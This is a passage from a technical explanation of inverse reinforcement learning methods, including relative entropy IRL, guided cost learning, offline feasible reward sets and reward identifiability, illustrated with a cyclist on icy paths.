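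The published scores fit this formula if the logarithms are to base 2 and a random agent would avoid the lava on 29% of runs, reach the yellow tile on 11% and do both on 10%. The true task then gets a factor of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. This factor does not depend on how the agent steered, so any other path that broke both rules would produce the same three scores, even one that deliberately headed for the lava.

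The slip probability matters because of the older model's optimism, which the two-path example showed. In the one-step version, random action succeeds 24% of the time, so the older model gives the failed attempt a factor of 0.1/0.76, or about 0.13. It makes the choice of right 3.6 times as likely as under random action, almost the same as in the causal model. But it also reduces the chance of slipping after that choice from 1 in 32 to about 1 in 870, because it assumes the agent can largely control whether it slips. The observed slip therefore counts 27 to 1 against the task, which outweighs the evidence from the choice of right.

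The comparison puts the older model at a disadvantage because it uses a single failed recording and assumes a success rate of 90%. If most of the demonstrations succeed, the older formula can still score the true task well. For example, if random action completes the true task 5% of the time, five successes add about 14.1 to the natural-log score and one failure subtracts about 1.7. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia don't report how the older model does on their six demonstrations, so the opening example is the only evidence for the reversal.

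In the 2017 paper, the learner started with the rules to recharge and avoid lava, and had to infer one more from five demonstrations. A small grammar generated 930 candidate rules, including odd ones such as "be wet before entering lava". The learner found exactly the intended rule, which forbids recharging while wet, in about 95 seconds.

The program could be fast because the model needs only the two success rates for each candidate. If two tasks fit the same demonstrations and one is stricter, the stricter one always scores at least as well, because random action satisfies it no more often. The program therefore had to calculate the random success rate for only 172 of the 930 candidates. But favouring stricter tasks also makes the score prone to overfitting. The task "follow one of exactly these five paths" would score better than the correct rule, and was excluded only because the grammar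 couldn't express it.

### Counting violations

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, also use random action as a yardstick, but they compare rule violations instead of probabilities. They look for a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "always p" or "p until q". The *violation cost* of a recording is the smallest number of time steps that one would have to skip to make the formula true, with later steps counting for less. A formula's score is the demonstrator's violation cost minus the expected cost of an agent acting uniformly at random, so a lower score is better. (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia describe the method as comparing an optimal agent with a random one, but the formulas use the demonstrator's own behaviour.)

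The score has a state-based version, which uses what happened, and an action-based version, which uses the violations expected from the demonstrator's chosen actions. To compare them, Kasenberg and Scheutz built a world called SlimChance, with one good state and one bad one. The action "try" leads to the good state 1% of the time, and not trying never does. The demonstrator wants to always be in the good state, so it tries at every step. In three recordings of ten steps each, it reaches the good state once.

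An evolutionary search then looked for short formulas with good scores. With the action-based score, "always good" was among the best formulas in all 20 runs. With the state-based score, it was among the best in only 2 runs, and the other 18 produced a formula that can never be true. Almost every outcome in SlimChance is a failure, so an analyst who ignores the actions has very little evidence of the demonstrator's preferences.

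Like the grid experiments, this method needs a known transition model, and it is slow. In a second world, with 77 states and a vacuum-cleaning robot, the action-based search took about nine hours on average. It never found the rule the robot had followed, which was roughly "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". It found "the room is always clean", which is shorter and leads to identical behaviour.

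### Searching without a list of candidates

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, address how to generate candidates. Their learner searches through finite automata, simple machines that read the colours of the tiles an agent visits and accept or reject the sequence. There are infinitely many such automata, so the search needs guidance about which to try next.

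The program guesses labels from surprising actions. In the paper's example, also on an eight-by-eight grid, the wind pushes an agent into the water. The agent then goes out of its way to visit a brown tile before continuing towards a yellow one. If the current candidate task is "recharge and avoid lava", the detour is improbable, since a shorter path was available. The program therefore guesses that the shorter path would have failed the task. It looks for small automata that agree with all the labels guessed so far, picks one as the next candidate and repeats the process. The final score adds the size of the automaton to the improbability of the demonstrations, so a more complicated task scores better only if it makes the demonstrations sufficiently more probable. The size term supplies the prior that the 2019 experiment lacked.

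When the program was given the rules about lava and recharging at the start, it found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds from one unfinished demonstration. Without those rules, it needed two complete demonstrations and about fifteen rounds. In both cases it learned that an agent that has been in the water must visit a brown tile before a yellow one. Both complete demonstrations appear to satisfy the true task, so the agent recovered from the slip in them. The experiment doesn't repeat the harder test of a demonstration that fails the task.

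The learned automata still differed from the true one, partly because some differences had no effect on behaviour within the fifteen steps the planner considered. Further searching cannot distinguish automata that differ only in these ways. One remedy is to ask the expert questions whose answers would separate the remaining candidates, and *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) is recent work in that direction.

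## Car racing and ball-in-a-cup: baseline trajectories instead of a transition model

In the grid experiments, the learner knew the exact probability of a slip. Outside a simulator this probability is usually unknown, and on the icy paths a wrong value was enough to reverse the sign of a weight. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) replaces the transition model with a second set of recordings, called *baseline trajectories*. These show somebody acting in the same environment, with the same chance of slipping, but not pursuing the expert's goal. The algorithm compares the expert's feature counts with those in the baseline trajectories.

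For the cyclist, an analyst could hire people to ride to her office and choose a path by tossing a coin. Suppose 100 of them go right and 10 get wet, while 100 go left and 30 get wet. In total, 40 of the 200 rides are wet, so the analyst can estimate the indifferent rate as 20% without measuring the ice.

### Staying close to the baseline

Let $Q$ be the distribution of trajectories that the baseline policy produces in the real environment. The method searches for the distribution $P$ that is closest to $Q$ while roughly matching the expert's feature counts:

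$$\min_P \sum_\tau P(\tau)\ln\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Bigl|\sum_\tau P(\tau)\,\phi_i(\tau) - \mu_i\Bigr| \le \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the total of feature $i$ along trajectory $\tau$, $\mu_i$ is the demonstrated count and $\varepsilon_i$ is a tolerance. The sum on the left is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy, which gives the method its name.

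To solve the problem, attach a multiplier $w_i$ to each feature constraint and a multiplier $\eta$ to the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)} - \sum_i w_i\phi_i(\tau) + \eta + 1 = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\tau) = \frac{Q(\tau)\,e^{\sum_i w_i\phi_i(\tau)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers $w_i$ are the reward weights. A trajectory's modelled probability is therefore its baseline probability, multiplied by about 2.7 for every unit of reward it collects, and rescaled.

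The tolerance comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. With a single feature, the weight stays at zero unless the expert's count differs from the baseline's by more than $\varepsilon$. For an event that happens at most once per ride, ten rides give a tolerance of about 0.39 at 95% confidence. If the cyclist ended up in the water through bad luck on six rides out of ten, when an indifferent rider would have done so on five, her weight would now be zero instead of positive. But the tolerance also hides real preferences. Even with 100 rides it is 0.12, which is larger than the 0.08 gap between her usual 12% and the baseline's 20%.

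Boularias and colleagues stress that the expert need not be optimal, and state that the learned policy's average reward differs from the expert's by at most $\sum_i \varepsilon_i |w_i|$. Like Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, this bound ensures only that the learned policy does about as well as the expert, whose performance includes the effect of any mistakes.

### How the transition probabilities cancel

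The algorithm adjusts each weight by the usual difference between the demonstrated and expected counts. Computing the expected count directly would require $P$, which contains the transition probabilities. *Importance sampling* avoids this by estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another, multiplying each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions.

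Split $Q(\tau)$ into $D(\tau)$, the probability of the starting state and all the transitions, and $U(\tau)$, the probability of the baseline's actions. Now let some policy act in the environment and collect a set $S$ of trajectories. If that policy gives the actions in $\tau$ a combined probability of $\pi(\tau)$, the ratio is

$$\frac{P(\tau)}{D(\tau)\,\pi(\tau)} = \frac{D(\tau)\,U(\tau)\,e^{\sum_j w_j\phi_j(\tau)}}{Z\,D(\tau)\,\pi(\tau)} = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{U(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)}\,e^{\sum_j w_j\phi_j(\tau)}$$

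$D(\tau)$ cancels because both policies face the same ice. $Z$ is still unknown, but the same samples provide an estimate of it, which leads to the gradient estimator:

$$\hat g_i = \mu_i - \frac{\sum_{\tau\in S}\frac{U(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)}\,e^{\sum_j w_j\phi_j(\tau)}\,\phi_i(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau\in S}\frac{U(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)}\,e^{\sum_j w_j\phi_j(\tau)}} - \alpha_i\varepsilon_i$$

with $\alpha_i = 1$ for weights of zero or more and $-1$ for negative ones. No transition probability appears anywhere in it. The ice affects the result only through the contents of $S$, since a slippery path contributes more wet rides.

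Each of the 40 wet rides among the 200 hired rides is weighted by $e^w$, and each of the 160 dry ones by 1. Without a tolerance, the expected count is $40e^w/(40e^w+160)$, which equals the cyclist's 0.12 when $w \approx -0.61$. The trajectory-level model gave the same $w$ when it had the true transition probabilities.

The people who supply the samples don't have to follow the baseline policy. Suppose they went left three times in four, but the analyst still wants to compare the cyclist with a coin-tosser. Each left ride counts as 0.5/0.75, or two thirds, and each right ride counts as 0.5/0.25, or 2. If 45 of 150 left rides and 5 of 50 right rides were wet, the corrected totals are again 40 wet and 160 dry. To make this correction, the analyst has to know how likely the sampler was to take each action. If the sampler follows the baseline policy, every ratio is 1 and the analyst doesn't need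 those probabilities.

The samples have to come from the expert's environment. If the hired riders went out on a milder day and only 5% of them got wet, the weight would be +0.95, the same as when the transition model contained too little ice.

### Cars, grids and a ball on a string

Boularias and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, with ten demonstrations in each. The first is a simulated car race with 5,100 states, in which the driver can speed up or slow down along one axis at a time. A command works 90% of the time at low speed but only 20% of the time at high speed. The driver receives a reward of −1 for leaving the track and 5 for reaching the finish line. The random samples came from a driver who picked commands uniformly at random.

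They compared the method with three others. The first was maximum entropy IRL, using a transition model estimated from random drives. The second was a version of maximum margin planning, an older method, that learned a new policy by trial and error after every change of the weights. The third copied the expert, choosing the car's action by a vote among the expert's actions in the nearest states. To score each learned reward, they computed its best policy using the simulator's true transition probabilities.

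Relative entropy IRL and maximum entropy IRL both produced nearly optimal drivers. The transition model was easy to estimate here, because the possible next states were given and only the success probability was unknown. Maximum margin planning did worse because it needed far more samples to find good policies, and copying needed 100 demonstrations.

(The tolerances in this experiment must have been smaller than Hoeffding's inequality suggests. For ten demonstrations of 40 steps, the published formula gives about 13 at 95% confidence, and no car finishes 13 races in 40 steps.)

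The second task was a 50-by-50 grid on which each move succeeded with probability 0.7 and otherwise sent the agent to a random neighbouring square. The goal was in one corner, and about a third of the other squares had a reward of −1. Maximum entropy IRL failed to learn that the goal was valuable, and its policies earned an average reward of zero. Boularias and colleagues attribute this to the transition model, which was inaccurate because the trajectories started from all over the grid. Relative entropy IRL recovered a reward similar to the expert's with only ten random trajectories.

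The third task was ball-in-a-cup, a toy in which the player swings a ball on a string and catches it in a cup. Boularias and colleagues left out the model-based method because they had no good model of the toy's dynamics. They recorded 17 human movements and used ten successful catches as demonstrations. They described the motion with 29 measurements, such as the distance between ball and cup, at each of ten points in time, which made 290 features. The other seven recordings, altered so that the ball missed, were the starting point for the robot's policy search. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, the learned reward led to a catch every time in simulation, averaged over three runs. Maximum margin planning needed more samples. They don't say what policy produced the sampled trajectories.

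These results are good evidence that sampled trajectories can replace a transition model, but much weaker evidence about an expert's own mistakes, because the unwanted outcomes in the two simulated tasks apparently came from the environment and the ball-in-a-cup demonstrations contained only successes.

### More or less than whom?

Snoswell and colleagues showed that the trajectory-level model and relative entropy IRL differ only in their reference distribution. The trajectory-level model uses the dynamics alone, while relative entropy IRL multiplies the dynamics by the baseline's action probabilities. If the baseline picks uniformly among four actions, each step multiplies a trajectory's probability by a quarter. When all trajectories have the same number of steps, this factor cancels, so relative entropy IRL matches the trajectory-level maximum entropy model. When the lengths differ, relative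 entropy IRL in effect subtracts an extra ln 4, about 1.39 units of reward, for every additional step.

So maximum entropy also has a baseline, although nobody has to choose it. Any other baseline changes the weights. Here is how the cyclist's weight on water changes when we change only the hired riders and keep her rides and the ice the same.

| How often the baseline goes right | Baseline's wet rides | Her wet rides | Weight on water |
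|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 12% | −1.15 |
| Half the time | 20% | 12% | −0.61 |
| 90%, as she does | 12% | 12% | 0 |
| Always | 10% | 12% | +0.20 |

By the earlier log-odds formula, a weight of −0.61 means that her odds of getting wet are 0.55 times those of a coin-tosser. The positive weight in the last row means only that she gets wet slightly more often than somebody who never takes the left path, so a machine would be wrong to treat it as a liking for water.

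*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* notes that a reference distribution is equivalent to one more feature, the logarithm of the reference probability, with its weight fixed at 1. A machine that maximises a reward built only from the other weights ignores that feature. Suppose the baseline riders are ordinary commuters who, like the cyclist, keep off the motorway. Her learned weight on motorways will be zero, so a machine that optimises the learned reward will take the motorway whenever it is quicker.

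Some methods define the reference over individual actions instead of whole trajectories. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Marketing* (2017) uses a deliberately non-uniform benchmark for each decision. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) multiply the reference probability of an action by the exponential of its advantage, and suggest a uniform or Gaussian reference in practice. The same ambiguity remains, because when the expert often takes an action, the demonstrations fit equally well whether the reward favours it or the reference already made it common.

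### A baseline with the expert's own errors

The cyclist rides through the puddle every morning because of her false belief about gravel. If the baseline riders are neighbours who have heard the same rumour and also ride through the puddle every time, the expected count equals hers whatever the weight on water is, so that weight stays at zero.

That is an improvement for this error, because the method no longer mistakes it for a preference, although it hasn't learned that the error is unwanted. If the neighbours are riding to other places, the comparison can still reveal where she wants to go. But neighbours who believe the rumour probably also share her wish to avoid lorries, and the subtraction removes that too. The ideal baseline would consist of people who share all of the expert's errors and none of her goals, and it's hard to see how an analyst could find them without already being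 able to tell her errors from her goals.

Partial overlap cancels only part of the accidents' effect. If beginners swerve into the water on 60% of rides and the cyclist does so on 40%, her weight is −0.81, which has the correct sign even though all her wet rides were accidents. The same accidents give her a weight of +0.98 if she is compared with a racing cyclist who swerves on 20% of rides. Boularias and colleagues used uniformly random policies in both simulated tasks, so their results don't show how much this matters in practice.

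### Real slips, imaginary luck

The sampled rides contain real slips, but the method is still optimistic in the same way as the trajectory-level model, because it reweights whole trajectories after the ice has affected them.

This seems to break the guarantee about average reward when outcomes are random. With exact matching the tolerance is zero, so the guarantee allows no loss. But on the icy paths, a real rider who made choices the way the fitted model does would get wet on 19.5% of rides, compared with 12% for the expert.

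An experiment by Snoswell and colleagues shows the effect such a mismatch can have. They used FrozenLake, a 16-square grid with slippery ice on which even the best policy reaches the goal in only about 82% of attempts. They gave their exact maximum entropy algorithm the true dynamics, but the learned reward still had some error however many demonstrations they added. When they removed the failed attempts, the error fell to zero. A likely reason is that recordings with only successes resemble the behaviour of an agent that can control when it slips, as the model assumes. Removing the failures is possible only if someone can tell which attempts failed.

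### Too few useful samples

If none of the hired riders gets wet, the expected count is zero at every weight, because the algorithm can only reweight rides that are in the sample. The cyclist's 12% is still above zero, so $w$ rises without limit unless the tolerance covers the gap. If neither she nor the baseline riders ever go near a cliff, the weight on cliffs stays at zero, and a machine would treat falling off one as harmless.

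*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states that the importance-sampling estimate of $Z$ is unbiased as long as the sampler gives every trajectory a positive probability. A uniformly random policy does this for every trajectory that can occur, but a finite sample can still miss rare events.

The grid experiment may be an example. A random walker spends about one step in 2,500 on any given square, so ten trajectories of 100 steps visit the goal 0.4 times on average, and most batches of ten never visit it. If the goal had its own feature, that feature's weight would then have risen simply because the expert reached the goal and the samples didn't. This is correct for a goal, but a square the expert reached only by slipping would gain weight in the same way.

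Even when the samples include the event, a few trajectories can dominate the estimate. In the car race, finishing has a true weight of 5, so a drive that finishes counts e⁵, or about 148, times as much as an otherwise equal drive that doesn't. If a random driver finishes on average once in 1,000 attempts, a sample of 1,000 drives might contain zero, one or two finishes. The predicted share of successful drives would then be 0%, 13% or 23%, so the gradient depends heavily on one or two lucky drives. The ratio $U/\pi$ can make the weights even more uneven, because it multiplies over steps. If the baseline is twice as likely as the sampler to take each of 40 actions, that trajectory gets a factor of 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

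### Guided cost learning

The ideal sampler would produce trajectories in proportion to their probability under the fitted model, so that every sample counted equally. But building it requires the reward that the analyst is trying to find. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) approximates this sampler in steps. A robot runs a rough controller, and the algorithm updates the reward using all the samples so far. The algorithm then improves the controller a little under the new reward, and the robot runs it again. The samples gradually move towards behaviour that scores highly under the current reward.

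In the notation above, the sampler $\pi$ keeps changing while the reference stays uniform over trajectories, although people often describe the method as having a changing baseline. Dividing by the sampler's probability keeps the meaning of the reward fixed. Earlier work had suggested leaving out that division. When Finn and colleagues did so on a simulated point mass with 40 demonstrations, they recovered roughly the right average path but greatly overestimated how much the paths varied.

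With small batches of samples, they also had to add the demonstrations to the comparison set, because otherwise the objective often became unbounded. This is the same kind of failure as the weight on water when no hired rider gets wet. But nobody knows how likely the expert was to produce each demonstration, so the algorithm estimates this by fitting a Gaussian to the demonstrations.

They then compared the method with relative entropy IRL on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. People first guided the robot's arm through each task up to 30 times. Both methods represented the reward with a neural network and started from a controller fitted to these demonstrations. Relative entropy IRL never put a plate in a dish rack, and it poured almonds into a cup successfully 10% of the time. Guided cost learning succeeded 100% of the time with the plate and 85% with the almonds, using slightly fewer samples.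 In simulation, giving the older methods more samples generally didn't help, since every sample came from the same distribution.

The learned reward didn't always transfer, though. When the robot relearned pouring from the finished reward alone, its success rate fell to 34%. The 85% success rate came from the policy trained alongside the reward on the new cup position, so for this task the policy was more useful than the reward.

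Guided cost learning needs no transition probabilities, but it does need a real or simulated environment in which to try each new controller. The robot made 90 runs to learn the dish task, and 75 and 130 for the two cup positions. In some of these runs, it pursued a reward that was still wrong. Such runs can do damage: when Finn and colleagues wrote a reward for the dish task by hand, the robot cracked a plate while learning from it. A broken plate is a minor loss, but similar trials with patients or in motorway traffic may be unacceptable, and the analyst may have only the expert's recordings.

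## Expert recordings with no other behaviour to compare them with

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli point out in *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) that most applications of IRL use a fixed dataset, and nobody can question the expert again or experiment in the environment.

Suppose the archive holds years of the cyclist's rides on icy mornings, but this time she always took the right-hand path, and got wet on 10% of the rides. The archive has no rides on the left-hand path, so the analyst doesn't know that 30% of rides there end in the water. How much can the analyst learn from these recordings about her attitude to water?

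### Certainly feasible, possibly feasible

The feasible reward set contains every reward under which the expert could not have done better. With $J(\pi;p,r)$ for the average total reward of policy $\pi$ under transition model $p$ and reward $r$, and $\pi^E$ for the expert's policy, the set is

$$\mathcal{R}_p = \Bigl\{\, r : J(\pi^E;p,r) = \max_{\pi} J(\pi;p,r) \,\Bigr\}$$

In 2021, Metelli and colleagues proposed that a learner should estimate this whole set of rewards and leave the choice of a single one for later. To test whether a reward belongs to the set, the learner has to compare the expert's policy with the alternatives, so it needs to know where the alternatives lead. More recordings of the same expert don't help if she never tries the alternatives.

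If the analyst knew both paths, the test would be easy. A wet ride scores $w$, so the right path is worth $0.1w$ and the left path $0.3w$. Going right is best whenever $w$ is zero or negative, so the feasible set excludes positive values of $w$, which would mean a liking for water.

Without that knowledge, Lazzati and colleagues define two sets that can be determined from the data, one inside the feasible set and one containing it. The inner set contains the rewards that are feasible under *every* transition model that agrees with the recordings, and the outer set contains those feasible under *at least one*. They prove that no learner can find a larger inner set or a smaller outer set from the same data.

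For the cyclist, the bracket is as wide as it could be. The left path might always be dry, in which case somebody who dislikes water should have taken it, so no negative $w$ is certain to be feasible. No positive $w$ is certain either, because the left path might always be wet. Even after years of recordings, the inner set therefore contains only $w = 0$, which would mean that she doesn't care about water. The outer set contains every number, because a dislike of water fits if the left path is wetter, and a liking fits if it is drier.

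A real archive is finite, so an analyst can only estimate even the results of the expert's own actions. PIRLO, one of the paper's algorithms, allows for this by covering every transition model within a margin of error. It returns two sets, and with high probability the true feasible set lies between them. An analyst can also use it to classify a reward from any other IRL method as feasible, infeasible or undecided. Lazzati and colleagues tried this on recordings of motorway driving.

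### Why a habitual mistake looks like a good choice

The cyclist's reward could also depend on the choice of path itself. Let $c$ be a bonus for steering right instead of left. Her rides are then worth $c + 0.1w$ on average. The left path could be worth as much as 0 if she dislikes water, or as much as $w$ if she likes it. A reward is therefore certain to be feasible only if

$$c \ge -0.1w \ \text{ when } w \le 0, \qquad c \ge 0.9w \ \text{ when } w > 0.$$

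With the earlier weight of −10.99, the bonus must be at least 1.10. So a dislike of water can belong to the inner set, but only if the reward also includes a bonus for her turning right. The bonus can never be negative.

Proposition 8.1 of *Offline Inverse RL* generalises this. It concerns an archive that comes only from an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation. For every reward in the inner set, every state $s$ that she reaches and every action $a$,

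$$r(s,\pi^E(s)) \ge r(s,a).$$

A reward that is certain to be feasible can't score an untried action above the one the expert took. The recordings can't rule out that the untried action leads to exactly the same states as hers. If it did, and also had a higher immediate reward, she should have taken it. A reward that scores the untried action higher is therefore infeasible under at least one possible transition model.

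The woman in the recordings rides through the puddle every morning because she believes that gravel punctures tyres. The proposition excludes from the inner set any reward that scores steering into the puddle below steering onto the gravel. An analyst who insists on certainty therefore can't conclude that she dislikes the water and puts up with it for the sake of something later. The analyst has to treat the puddle as at least as good as the gravel, and likewise for every other habitual mistake in the archive.

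A reward of 0 for whatever the expert did and −1 for anything else always passes the test. A machine that maximises this reward will copy the expert, including her mistakes. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that IRL from such an archive comes close to behavioural cloning, which simply copies recorded actions, and has the same limitations.

Occasional errors are also a problem because the theory assumes that the expert always acts the same way in a given state. The algorithms therefore learn her policy in that state from any one recording that passes through it. If she was there only once and jerked the handlebars because she sneezed, the algorithms learn the jerk as her policy for that state.

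### What a second set of recordings changes

Suppose the gravel leads to a locked gate, and only the route through the puddle reaches the office. A natural reward would give −1 for the puddle, 0 for the gravel and 10 for arriving at work. From her recordings alone, the analyst can't be certain that this reward is feasible, since the gravel might lead to the office too. Other people's rides all end at the gate, so adding them shows that the puddle route is worth 9 and the gravel route 0. The analyst can then be certain that the reward is feasible, even though it scores the puddle below the gravel.

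Proposition 8.2 covers the general case. If the learner knows the outcome of an untried action, and it differs from the outcome of the expert's action, then at least one certainly feasible reward scores the untried action higher.

These recordings do a different job from the baseline trajectories of relative entropy IRL, where the other riders' habits change the weights. Here they only show what each action leads to, so the riders may want anything at all, as long as they take the actions that the expert avoids. (The theory also assumes that they sometimes take hers.)

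But a second archive can make a false belief more damaging. In the park without a gate, gravel is a harmless route to the office, but the cyclist rides through the puddle because she thinks gravel punctures tyres. She dislikes wet feet and dislikes punctures even more. While the analyst has only her rides, her real reward stays in the outer set, because the analyst can't rule out that gravel punctures tyres. The other riders' recordings then show that it doesn't. Under the corrected transition model, she could have avoided the puddle without a puncture, so her real reward drops out of the feasible set even though the analyst now knows more about the park.

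### Behaviour fixes the reward only up to a potential

If the expert randomises, as in the maximum causal entropy model, she takes every action with some positive probability. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) observes that both her policy and the transition model can then be recovered from a long enough archive, provided that she can get from any state to any other. The archive may have to be very long, because she rarely takes actions she strongly dislikes.

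Even complete knowledge of both doesn't determine the reward. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of the expert's tendency to randomise and $\gamma$ her discount factor, and assume that the analyst knows both. Cao and colleagues prove that for *any* function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward produces the observed policy $\pi$ and makes $v(s)$ the value of each state to the expert:

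$$r(s,a) = \lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

The function $v$ is called a *potential*, and the policy does not determine it. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers, but the policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent ones, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves $n$ numbers undetermined, one value of $v$ for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions.

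For example, suppose the park has two states, so that at each step the cyclist is either on the dry side of the path or in the water. Steering right puts her on the dry side for the next step, and steering left puts her in the water. She steers right 80% of the time from either state. Let $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, and set the potential of the dry side to 0. The analyst can then choose any potential for the water, and each choice gives a different reward.

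| Potential of water | Dry, steers right | Dry, steers left | Wet, steers right | Wet, steers left | Predicted right turns | Right turns if the puddle dries up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | −0.22 | −3.61 | 3.78 | 0.39 | 80% | 97% |
| −4 | −0.22 | 0.39 | −4.22 | −3.61 | 80% | 35% |

Compared with the first row, the second gives her 2 less for steering into the water and 4 more at the next step. With a discount factor of one half, the later increase is worth 2 when she decides, so the two changes cancel. The third row does the opposite, raising the reward for steering in and lowering the next one. Her rides fit both rows equally well, although being in the water is pleasant under the second and miserable under the third.

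The last column shows what happens when the puddle has dried up and steering left also keeps her dry. In the second row, the penalty for steering left remains, but the later reward never comes. Each of the three reward functions now predicts different behaviour from the rider.

The earlier examples produced a single weight because the designer had already decided what the reward could depend on, an assumption that nothing in the recordings confirms. If the reward depends only on where the expert is, and not on how she steers, the only potential that works here is −2.77, and the reward for each step in the water is 2.77 lower than for a dry one. The reward is then fixed except for a constant that can be added to every step. Cao and colleagues give general conditions under which this happens.

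The theorem also uses the policy as it is, including any errors. If half of her left turns were accidental jerks of the handlebars, her deliberate steering would be 90% to the right, and the penalty for a step in the water would be 4.39. An analyst who didn't know about the jerks would calculate 2.77.

### Inferring the dynamics from the choices

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, try to recover the missing transition probabilities from the same archive. If a rider who hates water never takes the left path, the left path is probably wet, so her choices carry information about outcomes that nobody recorded. The method estimates the reward weights $w$, the expert's beliefs about the dynamics $p_A$ and the real dynamics $p$ by maximising

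$$\sum_t \Bigl[\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t;\,w,p_A) + \ln p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Bigr]$$

over all the recorded steps. The first term fits what she chose, and the second fits what happened next. The analyst has to supply a parametric form for both transition models. In tests on synthetic problems and on a transfer task, Herman and colleagues report more accurate rewards and transition models from fewer demonstrations.

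Different combinations of weights and beliefs can explain the same choices. The original cyclist, who went right on nine icy mornings out of ten, had a causal weight of −10.99, −21.97 or +10.99, depending on the assumed transition model. A method that infers the weight and her beliefs together can't determine which combination is correct from her choices alone. The recorded outcomes can identify it only if her beliefs match reality and she sometimes takes each path, because the analyst can then estimate $p_A$ for both paths from the data.

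*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei and colleagues, 2023) shows how this affects an algorithm. Fitting the recordings without further constraints raises the reward for the expert's actions and also distorts the transition model so that those actions appear to lead to better states. The algorithm then can't distinguish a high reward from an overoptimistic transition model. The remedy is a prior, which specifies which transition models and rewards are plausible before any data arrive. But where the recordings don't distinguish two explanations, the analyst gets whichever one the prior made more likely.

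### Exploring the environment

A more direct remedy is to have the learner try the left path. In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) let the learner act in the environment and use the remaining uncertainty about the feasible rewards to decide where to explore next. Lazzati and colleagues group this with methods that let the learner query the expert anywhere, an assumption they call far from realistic.

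Exploration provides what Proposition 8.2 requires, but it does not remove the assumption that the expert is optimal. A learner that tests the gravel itself will therefore reject the cyclist's real reward for the same reason as before.

### Grading rewards instead of sorting them

The feasible set treats a reward that narrowly fails in the same way as one that fails badly. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, illustrate this with an expert who chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. One candidate reward gives 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup. Another gives 0 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup. Neither makes the muffin the best choice, so neither is feasible, but the first is obviously closer. They therefore score each reward by how much the expert would lose under it:

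$$\overline{\mathcal{C}}(r) = \max_\pi J(\pi;p,r) - J(\pi^E;p,r)$$

The first muffin reward scores 0.01 and the second scores 1, where lower is better. An algorithm can then check whether each candidate reward's score is acceptable, one at a time, without describing an infinite set. This approach also needs less data in large environments. Lazzati and colleagues prove that learning the feasible set can require at least as many samples of the expert's actions as there are states, even when the dynamics and the reward have a simple linear structure.

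With a fixed archive, the score depends on unknown outcomes, so the paper defines robust versions of it. In the icy paths example, the rider always goes right, and the worst case is taken over everything the left path might be. With a weight of −0.5, she loses at most 0.05 per ride, because she is already dry 90% of the time. With a weight of +0.5, she might be losing 0.45. The inner and outer sets couldn't separate these two rewards, but the worst-case loss is smaller if she dislikes water. This is a reason to prefer that reward, but it doesn't rule out the other, since in the best case both losses are zero.

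The framework also has room for an expert who makes mistakes. The analyst states a range for how much reward she loses, and every reward that puts her loss within that range counts as feasible. If wet feet cost the gravel-avoiding cyclist 1 unit each morning, an upper limit of 1 keeps her real reward in the set. If the lower limit is 0, though, a reward for riding through puddles stays in as well, with a perfect score. Somebody has to know roughly how bad she is, and the recordings can't supply that figure. (Several imperfect experts with the same goal can narrow the set further.)

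The scores also depend on scale. Dividing a reward by 100 divides its score by 100, and the all-zero reward always scores 0, so comparing scores only makes sense for rewards of similar size.

### Demonstrations in several environments

The table of potentials suggests another remedy, which is to observe the expert under changed dynamics. If the cyclist's archive continues after the puddle dries up and she now steers right 97% of the time, the potential of the water must have been about 4. The recordings from the first park could not determine this. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for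 this when two experts share a reward. A fixed archive may happen to include a change in dynamics, for instance if it covers both icy and dry seasons.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environments instead. A robotics laboratory can easily change an object's friction or weight, but each new demonstration takes a skilled person's time. Their algorithm first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it repeatedly picks the environment where the expert's behaviour would depend most on the parts of the reward that are still most uncertain.

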